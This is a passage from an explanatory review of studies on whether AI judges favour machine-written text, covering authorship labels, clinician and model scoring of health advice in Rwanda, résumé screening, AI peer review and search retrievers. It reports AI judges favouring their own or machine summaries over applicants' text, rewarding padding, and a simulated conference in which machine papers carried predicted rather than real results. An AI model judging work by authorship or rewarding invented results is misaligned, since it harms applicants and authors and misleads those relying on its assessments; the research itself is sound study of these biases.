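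Without labels, the workers could hardly tell which text a person had written. They guessed correctly about half the time for the introductions and arguments and 57% of the time for the summaries. They slightly preferred the machine versions of all three. The table shows how often they chose the human text.

| Text | No labels | Truthful labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
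| Wikipedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |

Zhu and colleagues report that people favoured text labelled as human by over 30%, a relative increase over the blind condition. For the introductions, the rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 percentage points, or about a third of 48.8%. The last column uses the Queneau study's calculation, and its figures of 32 to 37 points are close to that study's 34.3 for models.

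People therefore don't have one fixed label bias that models exaggerate. The Queneau readers were well educated, most read fiction regularly, and they had a definite style to look for. Zhu's workers did short, low-paid tasks with pairs of texts that were hard to tell apart, so the label may have been the easiest way to choose.

In one experiment, labels influenced people much more than they influenced models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy. People had written all the comments with AI help, but the researchers told different groups different things about the source. On a 5-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. The labels made little difference to ratings of the sound comments.

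Unlike the Queneau study, this one can separate a bonus for human authorship from a penalty for AI authorship, because each person saw only one label. The AI label left the ratings close to those of the unlabelled group, while the human label raised them by almost a full point. People were more lenient with bad arguments when they were labelled as human, rather than harsher when they were labelled as AI.

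Speed may have contributed to the labels' effect. Participants told that a person had written the comments, with or without AI help, finished about three minutes sooner than the others. The Queneau readers were also faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds per choice compared with 116 without. Both results are consistent with people using the label as a shortcut.

Pride may matter too. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people don't want to concede that machines are more creative, though they didn't test this. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) offers some indirect support. People who were confident in their own writing were more likely to lower their ratings after learning that a writer had used AI, while less confident people rarely did. Confident writers may feel they have more to lose, or they may care more about who did the work.

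### Did models learn the bias from people?

Haverals and Martin argue that models absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity. The text that models learn from may often pair mentions of AI writing with criticism, and further training on people's preferences may teach them to defer to human work. This is plausible, since every model leaned the same way as the people did. But the researchers didn't compare models before and after preference training or examine any training data, so the experiment doesn't establish where the bias came from.

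The models could also have been following a cue in the prompt. Each label stood directly above its passage, so a model trained to be helpful might infer that the user wanted the label to count. The instructions also introduced the task as a transformation of Queneau's story and asked which version "more authentically" captured the style, which makes a passage marked "by Queneau" look like the expected answer. Neutral labels weaken this explanation but don't rule it out, since a model that has just read Queneau's name might interpret "human-authored" as meaning Queneau.

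Naming the source in a prompt doesn't always change a model's ratings, though. Nahar and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same instructions about the source as people received, to make sure that they took note of it. Their ratings barely changed with the label. This is evidence against both automatic compliance and a prejudice that affects every judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both studies, so newer models can't entirely explain the difference. It may come from the task, because a fallacy is something definite to look for, while the choice of the better Cockney accent is largely a matter of taste. The models in the fallacy study also rated one comment at a time, with no opposing label beside it.

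A third possibility is that models treat the label as evidence of quality. A judge that can't decide between two passages might reasonably favour the one labelled as a published novelist's. This would explain why labels mattered most in close calls and why Queneau's name added to the effect. It might also explain the lipogram, where GPT-4's version used the forbidden *e* nine times, yet the models chose it 64% of the time under the human label and 29% under the AI label. Models are poor at spotting individual letters, so they may have relied on the label instead. People, who could check the letters, chose this version less often under the human label (18%) than under the AI label (39%), though with about 30 people per condition this could be chance.

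The models still preferred "a human" to "an award-winning AI", so quality doesn't explain everything either. Unless they discounted the award, this looks more like a specific preference for human authors.

An AI label can also help. In an experiment by Chae and colleagues, models gave higher scores to story ingredients labelled as their own selection. Both labels in the experiment described the work of a language model, so a general prejudice against AI can't explain the difference. Of the four qualities scored, the label affected coherence least, by 0.29 points, compared with 0.53 for originality. Similarly, clarity was the argument that switched sides least often in the Queneau study.

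Chae and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they repeated the experiment with 90 machine-written research proposals. They first had another model even out the style, then told each judge that a proposal was either its own or another model's. On 10-point scales, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and overall scores by 0.20, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A simple liking for one's own work would not lower any score. The models seem to have associated the label with proposals that are more exciting and harder to carry out.

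The effects of other labels also depend on the name. According to Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Saraf and colleagues found that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Models therefore appear to have learned associations with many kinds of source, and a preference for human authors is probably one of them. To investigate where this preference comes from, researchers could tell the judges that the labels were assigned at random, which should remove the effect if models are treating labels as evidence. They could also test models before preference training to see whether the bias is already there.

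Leysen and colleagues tested more recent models with a less conspicuous cue. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI, and changed only that statement. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then rated the papers. None gave significantly different ratings when the statement reported using AI for writing, coding or research advice than when it reported no AI use. Three gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper, and all six gave lower average ratings when it said AI had done everything.

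That last statement also left out a sentence in which the authors took responsibility for the content, and the reviewers may have been reacting partly to that omission. But every statement mentioned AI, so the gradual pattern doesn't look like a reflex against the word.

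## Answers to Rwandan health workers: clinicians who favour clinicians

In most of the experiments with unlabelled work, AI judges favoured machine work more than people did, but it was unclear how much of that was bias. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical advice in Rwanda, reported that clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family. But the same clinicians gave the models' answers higher average scores than the human ones, so it isn't clear what the result means.

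Medical researchers rarely test whether AI judges favour their own model's work. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies, of which only 13 tested their AI judges for any kind of bias. Two of those 13 tested for own-model preference, and one tested for a preference for longer answers.

### Six answers to each question

The questions came from 101 community health workers, who have narrow training but often provide frontline care. They used a phone app to record descriptions of typical patients and ask for advice. One had taken a distressed woman to a quiet place during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide and wanted to know how else to help her.

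In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners and senior nurses wrote one human answer to each question, and five models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Meditron-70B) each wrote another. Six other clinicians then scored all the answers to 524 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context.

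Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed it with a supervisor until their scores were no more than a point apart. The team dropped 18 questions on which they couldn't agree. The human scores are therefore partly negotiated and don't show how much the clinicians disagreed at first.

Williams and colleagues had five AI judges score the same answers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-OSS and MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The prompt included four examples of human scoring and an instruction to the judges not to let length or phrasing influence their scores.

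### The reported preferences

The study's results are odds ratios, where 1 means no preference. If a judge would otherwise give an answer a high rating 50% of the time (odds of 1 to 1), an odds ratio of 2.65 raises that to about 73% (odds of 2.65 to 1).

| Judge | Answer from the judge's own group | Answer one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.65 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.66 | 3.38 |
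| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.05 | 1.98 |
| MedGemma | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not reported | 2.57 |

The clinicians' own group was all the human answers, and a model's was the answers from its own model family. Claude has no figure for its own group because no Claude model wrote answers. GPT-OSS showed no clear preference, and MedGemma rated its own group lower than the rest. Williams and colleagues concluded that all the AI judges were substantially less biased than the human judges.

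### The clinicians scored the models higher

The clinicians in fact scored the models' answers higher than the human ones. For answers in English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5 and Meditron, the weakest model, averaged 3.99. Rutunda and colleagues found that all five models beat the human answers on all 11 criteria, and that Gemini outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points.

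An odds ratio of 2.65 in favour of human answers can't describe those scores directly, so it must come from a regression that adjusts for something else. The paper's main text doesn't specify that regression.

Adjusting for length wouldn't be enough to turn an odds ratio below 1 into 2.65. Only one answer in six was human, so if the researchers standardised length across all the answers, the human ones were at most about 2.7 standard deviations shorter than the machine ones on average. At an odds ratio of 1.20 per standard deviation of length, correcting for that gap would raise the odds for human answers by a factor of 1.6 at most.

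More likely, the regression also uses the AI judges' scores to estimate how good each answer was. The 2.65 would then mean that the clinicians rated human answers higher than the AI judges' scores would predict. This is a version of the difference of gaps, so it can't show whether the clinicians favoured human answers or the AI judges favoured AI answers.

The published ratio of 2.65 may also be inverted, since its reciprocal, 0.38, would fit the raw scores. The human scores are public, so other researchers could check. Until someone does, the ratio is poor evidence that people are the more biased judges.

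### How much could length explain?

The clinicians wrote shorter answers than the models did. Colleagues rated the general practitioners' answers 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but 3.38 for including everything important.

Some of the AI judges rewarded length much more than the clinicians did. If an answer is one standard deviation shorter, its odds of a higher rating fall by a factor of 3.38 with Gemini and 1.20 with the clinicians. The ratio of those factors is 2.8, slightly more than the whole own-group effect of 2.65. Averaged over the five AI judges, the ratio is about 1.6, so the human answers would have to be about 2.2 standard deviations shorter than the AI answers for length to explain the whole effect. That seems like a lot, but length could easily explain part of the effect if the regression doesn't already adjust for it.

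A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it covers more, but every AI judge except GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, which suggests that the judges were also rewarding padding. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case from *The Unreliable Judges*, in which researchers matched long medical answers with unrelated questions and the answers still received high scores.

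The own-group column would mostly miss any advantage that machine answers gained from their length, because the longer answers came from several model families.

### One model family is not all machines

The human and machine figures in that column also measure different things. A clinician judge's own group includes every human answer, while Gemini's includes only the Gemini answers, so the other four models count as outsiders along with the clinicians.

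Suppose a clinician adds one point to every human answer and Gemini adds one point to every machine answer. The two biases are equally strong, but a simple comparison of averages makes Gemini's look a fifth as large. The clinician's bias raises the average for human answers by a full point over the rest. Gemini's bias raises its own answers by a point, but it also raises four of the five answers they are compared with. The comparison group's average therefore rises by 0.8, which leaves a measured preference of 0.2 points.

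Williams and colleagues don't report a comparable figure, which would set all five models' answers against the human ones for every AI judge, including Claude. In the figures they do report, same-family preference seems modest. In another medical test, Ansari and colleagues found that all eight of their newer models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. That test had no human answers, either for comparison or as a standard for judging.

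Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared German discharge summaries written by humans with summaries by a Qwen model. Medical experts favoured the Qwen summary in 7.4% of comparisons and called 8.0% ties. GPT-OSS favoured the Qwen summary in 33.7%. A measure of bias toward a judge's own model family would miss this difference, because GPT-OSS and Qwen belong to different families.

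Part of that difference could be noise, since random mistakes push a judge's result toward 50%. The experts could also usually tell which summary was human-written, since that was one of the criteria and they agreed on it almost perfectly. Pakull and colleagues report a separate test in which all six judges leaned toward machine text. It measures how often a judge switched to the machine's summary when the order changed, but a judge that favours the first summary would appear to produce the same pattern.

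### Could the clinicians tell who had written what?

Neither paper on the Rwandan answers states in its main text whether the raters knew who wrote each answer. Even with the names removed, raters might have recognised the clinician's answer, because each rater scored six answers to the same question, five of them by machines. In the published example, about the distressed woman, the clinician wrote a single paragraph that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder and advised sending her to a psychiatrist. Gemini wrote several hundred words under capitalised headings, with breathing exercises, advice on the genocide commemorations and praise for the health worker.

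The raters may have known some of the writers, because the same director at Butaro District Hospital recruited both them and the general practitioners who wrote answers. If the raters favoured human answers, they may have been favouring colleagues, or advice that matched their own training, rather than human writers in general.

All the human scores come from these six raters. Because they gave tens of thousands of scores between them, the published interval around 2.65 is narrow, from 2.47 to 2.84. The interval doesn't account for how another six clinicians, or clinicians at another hospital, would have judged.

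### Were they rewarding local knowledge?

Clinicians in Rwanda know which drugs a rural clinic stocks and what a health worker is allowed to do. An answer that takes this into account could deserve a higher score than an AI judge would give it. The two groups' scores would then differ because of expertise rather than bias. Williams and colleagues suggest that human raters mainly contributed knowledge of the clinical context.

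The scores give this only limited support. If the raters had been rewarding colleagues for local knowledge, the human answers should have scored well on understanding of the local context, but the raters scored all five models higher on that too. Local knowledge could still have affected other criteria, such as the likelihood of harm. Own-group figures for each criterion would help settle the question, but the study gives only one figure for all 11 together.

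The AI judges did much worse on another criterion, the potential for demographic bias (by age, gender, ethnicity or similar), and none matched the clinicians. The AI judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found problems in some. Williams and colleagues conclude that the models can't recognise biased advice, which is worrying if hospitals want to use them as monitors. The clinicians may not have been right in each case, but it would be surprising if some 3,000 answers contained no bias.

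This blind spot can't explain the clinicians' apparent preference for human answers, though. On this criterion too, the clinicians scored the models higher than their colleagues, while the AI judges scored nearly everyone the same, so the clinicians favoured the models more than the AI judges did.

### Juries of AI judges

Williams and colleagues also combined the AI judges into juries, hoping that their errors would cancel out. This was plausible, because GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians and Gemini much more lenient. They counted a judge or jury as equivalent on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians'.

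| Judge or jury | Criteria with equivalent scores, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 |
| Jury with equal weights | 1 |
| Jury weighted to minimise squared errors | 4 |
| Jury weighted to minimise absolute errors | 5 |

The best jury gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16. It matched the clinicians on one more criterion than Claude did alone. This small gain may be overstated, because the researchers tested the jury on the same 11 criteria they had used to fit its weights to the clinicians' average scores. The equal-weight jury, which was not fitted to those scores, did worse than three of its members.

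Juries' agreement with the clinicians varied less across languages. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' on average, while the gap between the equal-weight jury's scores and the clinicians' hardly changed.

These results don't show whether a jury reduces own-kind preference. Equivalence concerns the average score across all the answers, so a jury could match the clinicians' average while scoring machine answers too high and human answers too low. If all five judges favour machine text, averaging their scores won't remove that preference.

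### Do clinicians elsewhere prefer human answers?

Other studies don't show a general preference among clinicians for human work. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians ranked answers by GPT-4 and Meta AI above answers by other physicians, and physicians in Africa preferred GPT-4 particularly strongly. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* reports a blinded comparison of one-line patient summaries, in which reviewers preferred the model's version in 50 of 99 cases and the physician's in 38. With ties left out, that difference could be due to chance, but the reviewers also rated the model's summaries as more accurate and more useful.

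The German experts, however, clearly preferred human discharge summaries, and a smaller study leaned the same way. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians in Israel each submitted five difficult cases and received four answers to each, one by a human researcher and three by models. The team gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style, which removes the most obvious clues in the Rwandan example. The physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). With eight ratings and only 25 human answers, a few of those differences could be due to chance. The human writers were also trained in searching the medical literature and had no AI tools, so their answers may have been better than a busy clinician's.

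## Job applications and research work judged by models

Job applicants could miss out on interviews if the model screening them prefers machine prose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had each of nine models choose between a job seeker's description of themselves and one it had written. The six strongest models chose their own at least 96% of the time. Some of that preference may have been justified, because the two descriptions often contained different facts.

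### One applicant, two summaries

The researchers took 2,245 résumés in 24 occupations from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. Job seekers had written them before chatbots were in wide use. The experiment changed only the summary at the top, where applicants describe themselves in a few sentences:

1. Remove the applicant's summary from the résumé.
2. Give the rest of the résumé to a model and ask for a new summary of 30 to 80 words.
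3. Show the same model both summaries, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and ask which candidate is stronger.

In one example, an applicant seeking a customer service job mentioned a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4-turbo's version listed a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and top customer satisfaction ratings. The judge saw only the summaries and was told to weigh relevance, skills and experience, so a judge that picked GPT-4-turbo's version could just have been following its instructions.

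Xu and colleagues also ran a version that avoids most of this problem. They told each model to make the applicant's own summary clearer and more polished without adding or removing anything. Many applicants probably use chatbots this way, and this version is the better test of bias toward machine wording.

### Two measures of the bias

The simpler measure is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the human one. GPT-4o's gap of 97.6 points means it picked its own summary 98.8% of the time.

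The second measure tries to compare summaries of equal quality. The researchers fitted a regression, which in words is:

log-odds of choosing a summary = *β* (if the judge wrote it) + adjustments for style and for overlap with the rest of the résumé

The style adjustments cover features such as length, long words, emotional tone and use of pronouns. The adjusted bias is then

e^*β* / (1 + e^*β*) − 1 / (1 + e^*β*)

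For GPT-4o, *β* is 2.305, so the odds of it choosing its own summary over an otherwise similar human one are about 10 to 1. It would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%, a bias of 82 points. The table gives both measures in percentage points.

| Judge | New summary, raw | New summary, adjusted | Revised summary, raw | Revised summary, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 48.7 |
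| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 50.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −11.0 | −5.9 |

The study's headline range of 67% to 82% is the adjusted bias of the first six models on new summaries. Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 92% in their October 2025 conference version. A June 2026 statement from the University of Maryland's business school, *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds*, uses the newer range of 67% to 82%.

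The adjusted figures for new summaries are less reliable than they look. GPT-4o picked the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, which is very little data for a regression with more than a dozen adjustments. The features also describe style rather than quality, so two summaries can match in length, tone and pronouns while one is much more convincing. With revised summaries, GPT-4o picked the human version in about 230 pairs, so its figure of 48.7 is based on more data.

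### What people thought of the summaries

The researchers hired 18 people to judge the pairs through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The study doesn't describe any of them as recruiters. Nine compared human summaries with new ones by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, and the other nine compared the models' summaries with each other. Each person judged 30 pairs without knowing who had written what. They could open the full résumé, which the models couldn't see when judging.

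Xu and colleagues report that all three models consistently chose their own summaries, even where people had preferred the human-written one. They leave out an important number, which is how often people preferred the human-written summary. Their measure compares how often the judge picks its own summary when people preferred it with how often the judge picks the human-written summary when people preferred that one.

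Suppose people prefer the model's summary in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks the model's summary in all 100. The judge agrees with people in 100% of the pairs where they prefer the model's summary and in 0% of the pairs where they prefer the other one, so the measure shows the largest possible bias. But the judge picks the model's summary only 10 percentage points more often than people do, and some of the 10 votes it disagrees with may have been careless.

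Human employers may also like polished résumés. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic writing help improved job seekers' résumés and led to more hires. If recruiters share some of the models' preferences, the models' bias relative to recruiters is smaller than it appears in the table. Nobody seems to have measured that bias on these pairs.

### Does each model favour itself?

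The study calls its result self-preference, but its comparison with human summaries can't show whether a model prefers its own writing or AI writing in general, because each model judged only its own summaries against the human ones. Testing this would require GPT-4o, for example, to also choose between DeepSeek's summary and the applicant's.

The comparisons between models offer a partial answer. These are the raw gaps in percentage points, where a minus sign means that the judge preferred its rival's summary to its own:

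| Judge | Rival | New summaries | Revised summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +52 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +45 | −50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +2 | +60 |

Two judges with the same preferences would have equal and opposite gaps. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come close to this in both versions, because each preferred DeepSeek's summaries. All three judges, including GPT-4o itself, ranked GPT-4o's revisions last. Yet GPT-4o preferred those revisions to the applicants' originals by 79 points, which is hard to explain as bias toward its own writing.

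Llama 3.3 70B fits this pattern less well. The other two judges clearly preferred their own new summaries to Llama's, while Llama showed almost no preference between its own and theirs. Llama may have slightly favoured its own text, offsetting a real difference in quality, or it may have found all the machine summaries about equally good. After the regression adjustments, no model favoured its own new summaries over a rival's by more than 15.5 points. There were too few human votes to help, and none of the own-model effects based on them was statistically significant.

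Xu and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the preference in this study is for machine summaries in general. Żatuchin's reanalysis of the product listings suggested a similar preference.

### A simulated shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists for each of the 24 occupations. They drew five candidates at random and entered each one twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the model doing the judging. The model then picked four of the ten entries to interview. The researchers repeated this 30 times per occupation with each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

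Xu and colleagues report that applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. The chart labels these figures as the AI percentage minus the human percentage, so they appear to be differences in percentage points. If they are shares of the four shortlist places, the relative advantage is larger than the reported figures. A gap of 23 points would give each machine-written entry a 49% chance of an interview and each human-written one a 31% chance. With a gap of 60 points, the chances would be 64% and 16%, so a machine-written entry would have four times the chance of a human-written one.

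But several assumptions make the simulation a poor guide to a real labour market:

- Half of the entries use the judge's own model, and nobody uses a different one. The simulation therefore can't show that an applicant needs the *same* model as the employer. Judging by the comparisons between models, DeepSeek's summaries might have done better with GPT-4o than GPT-4o's own.
- The model sees only summaries, with no job description. In a real application, it could also weigh work history and education.
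- The human and machine entries count as equally good because they describe the same people, although the machine summaries could draw on facts that the applicants had left out of theirs.
- Every candidate competes against a copy of themselves, so qualifications can't outweigh wording as they might between two different people.

### Two remedies

The researchers first told the judge to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumés. They then had the judge vote with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table shows the adjusted bias against human summaries, in percentage points.

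| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well for Llama but left most of the bias in the other two models. Xu and colleagues chose both remedies to disrupt self-recognition, which they consider a likely cause of the bias. The instruction doesn't test that idea well, since it refers to humans and AI in general rather than the judge's own writing. In earlier tests, models mostly couldn't pick out their own text.

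The vote probably looks less biased because the small models showed little preference of any kind. In the regression for the 1B model, authorship and style together explained almost none of its choices. If both small models chose at random, they would outvote the large one a quarter of the time, which would halve its gap but also halve any justified preference. The study doesn't test whether the vote picks better candidates, and an employer could get much of the same reduction by randomly ignoring some of the AI judge's choices.

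### AI reviewers and machine-written papers

A reviewer of a research paper should look for errors in the method and results as well as judge the wording. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and 100 machine-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 came up with the ideas for the machine papers and DeepSeek-V3 wrote them. DeepSeek-R1 also played the three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the chair. Each paper's final score was the average of seven ratings from 1 to 10, and a paper needed a 6 to be accepted.

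| Papers | Average score | Accepted | Won against a paper on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 6.21 | 78% | 66% |
| Human | 5.94 | 49% | 26% |

The scores differed by less than 0.3 points. The acceptance rates differed so much because most papers scored close to the threshold.

To save time, the system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. This gave the machine papers an unfair advantage, because invented results can be tidier than real ones, which are often mixed. The reviewers may therefore have been rewarding good results as well as good prose. That would still be a serious failure, but a different one from a bias toward machine authors.

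Other reviewers gave similar scores to papers on three of the ten topics. GPT-4o favoured the machine papers by 0.18 points, DeepSeek-R1 by 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.35. Gemini favoured DeepSeek's papers more than DeepSeek did, so the result can be explained without assuming that models prefer their own work.

Li and colleagues also had people compare the papers, but only in the 15 pairs where the AI reviewer had favoured the machine paper most. The 13 participants had graduate-level training in computer science, and about half had reviewed papers before. Three were also authors on the study. Two participants judged each pair without knowing which paper was which. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine paper in 33.3%, although the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin.

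With 30 judgements, this comes to about 17 votes against 10, which could easily be due to chance. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also tends to select the reviewer's largest mistakes. A random sample of pairs would have been a fairer test of how much people and AI reviewers disagree.

The study's best evidence about wording comes from human papers that a model polished. Rewording 40% of the text without changing the content raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the gap between human and machine papers. The polished papers had started below the average for human work, so some of the rise could come from simply scoring them again. The reviewers weren't rewarding length, because the machine papers were shorter, at about 4,600 words against 5,500 for the human papers.

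*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested how tone affects newer models by having six AI reviewers score 504 papers in their original form and in rewritten versions. Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored rewrites in a more confident style significantly higher than the originals. AI judges' apparent preference for AI writing may therefore be partly a preference for a confident style, which human authors can also use.

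### Evidence from real reviews

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine learning conferences. Reviews written with AI help were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and papers written with AI help were more often weak. As a result, AI-assisted reviews seemed especially lenient toward AI-assisted papers, but this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the papers.

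Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 60% of AI-assisted papers and 30% of other papers are weak, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.6 points on average and the others gain 0.3. The reviewers then seem to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.3 points, though they pay no attention to who wrote them.

Reviews written entirely by AI had a more extreme version of this problem, with scores too close together to separate good papers from bad. This bunching can shrink a gap in quality, but it wouldn't put the worse group of papers ahead. It therefore doesn't explain why the machine papers scored higher in *LLM-REVal*, unless they really were better as written.

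*AiraXiv* (2026) reports a result that goes against *LLM-REVal* more directly. On AiraXiv, a publishing platform for human and AI researchers, AI reviewers gave machine-written submissions lower average scores than human-written ones. The paper reports this separately for papers that human experts had accepted and papers they had rejected, which is only a rough control for quality because papers with the same verdict can still differ a good deal. The AI reviewers were also fairly good at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. Given one of each, they scored the accepted paper higher 78% of the time.

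At ICLR 2026, AI review scores predicted acceptance somewhat less well than human scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 8,015 papers. Average human scores separated accepted from rejected papers 82% of the time, and AI scores 71%. The human reviews had probably influenced those decisions, so this isn't an independent test of who judged better.

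The research on manuscripts is thus less consistent than that on résumés. AI reviewers respond to polish and confidence, but they did not favour machine-written work in the two studies that used real submissions and accounted for quality. In an earlier experiment, models chose machine-written versions more often than people did, but the judges saw only abstracts.

### Newer models on real work tasks

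Most of these judges are at least a model generation old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested newer models on its own everyday work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It holds them to the standard it expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's scoring guide.

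In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The study measured how well models do work, not how well they judge it, so it has no preference gap to compare with those from the hiring and reviewing experiments.

Tasks like these could still make a good test of AI judges. If a model's attempt falls short of Epoch's standard and a staff member's meets it, a model that picks its own attempt is favouring the worse work by that standard. The model would have to judge in a new chat, because a model that has just finished a task may be able to identify its own version, and label bias could then add to any preference for the prose.

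## Search systems: how training can teach a preference for machine text

Many of the neural retrievers used in modern search are small and public, so researchers can retrain them on different data and see whether their preferences change. Outside researchers can't rerun the original training of GPT-4o or Claude to find out why those models favour some texts over others.

A neural retriever converts each query and each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. To score a document, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For example, a query of (2, 1) would give a document of (3, 1) a score of 7 and a document of (1, 2) a score of 4, so the first would rank higher. The retriever is trained on queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, called positives, and other passages, called negatives.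 Training adjusts the embeddings until the positives tend to score higher. Older keyword methods such as BM25 count the words that a query and a document share, giving rare words more weight, and don't learn from relevance labels.

### The discovery of "source bias"

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that neural retrievers often ranked machine rewrites above human originals with the same meaning, which they called "source bias". The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia documents, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and searched the mixture. The table shows how often a relevant abstract, human or machine-written, came first in the results.

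| Search method | Human original first | Machine rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 (neural re-ranker) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

A re-ranker reads the query and each document together and reorders the results of an earlier search, in this case BM25's top 100. The re-ranker had the largest preference for machine text. BM25 leaned toward the human abstracts here but had no preference when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes keyword methods' preferences as varied.

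The rewrites don't seem to be better answers than the originals. In a blind check of 50 pairs from each collection, raters found the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of pairs and equally well written in at least 86%. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, and "equal" is an easy answer to give, but few studies of AI judges have a human baseline this close to neutral.

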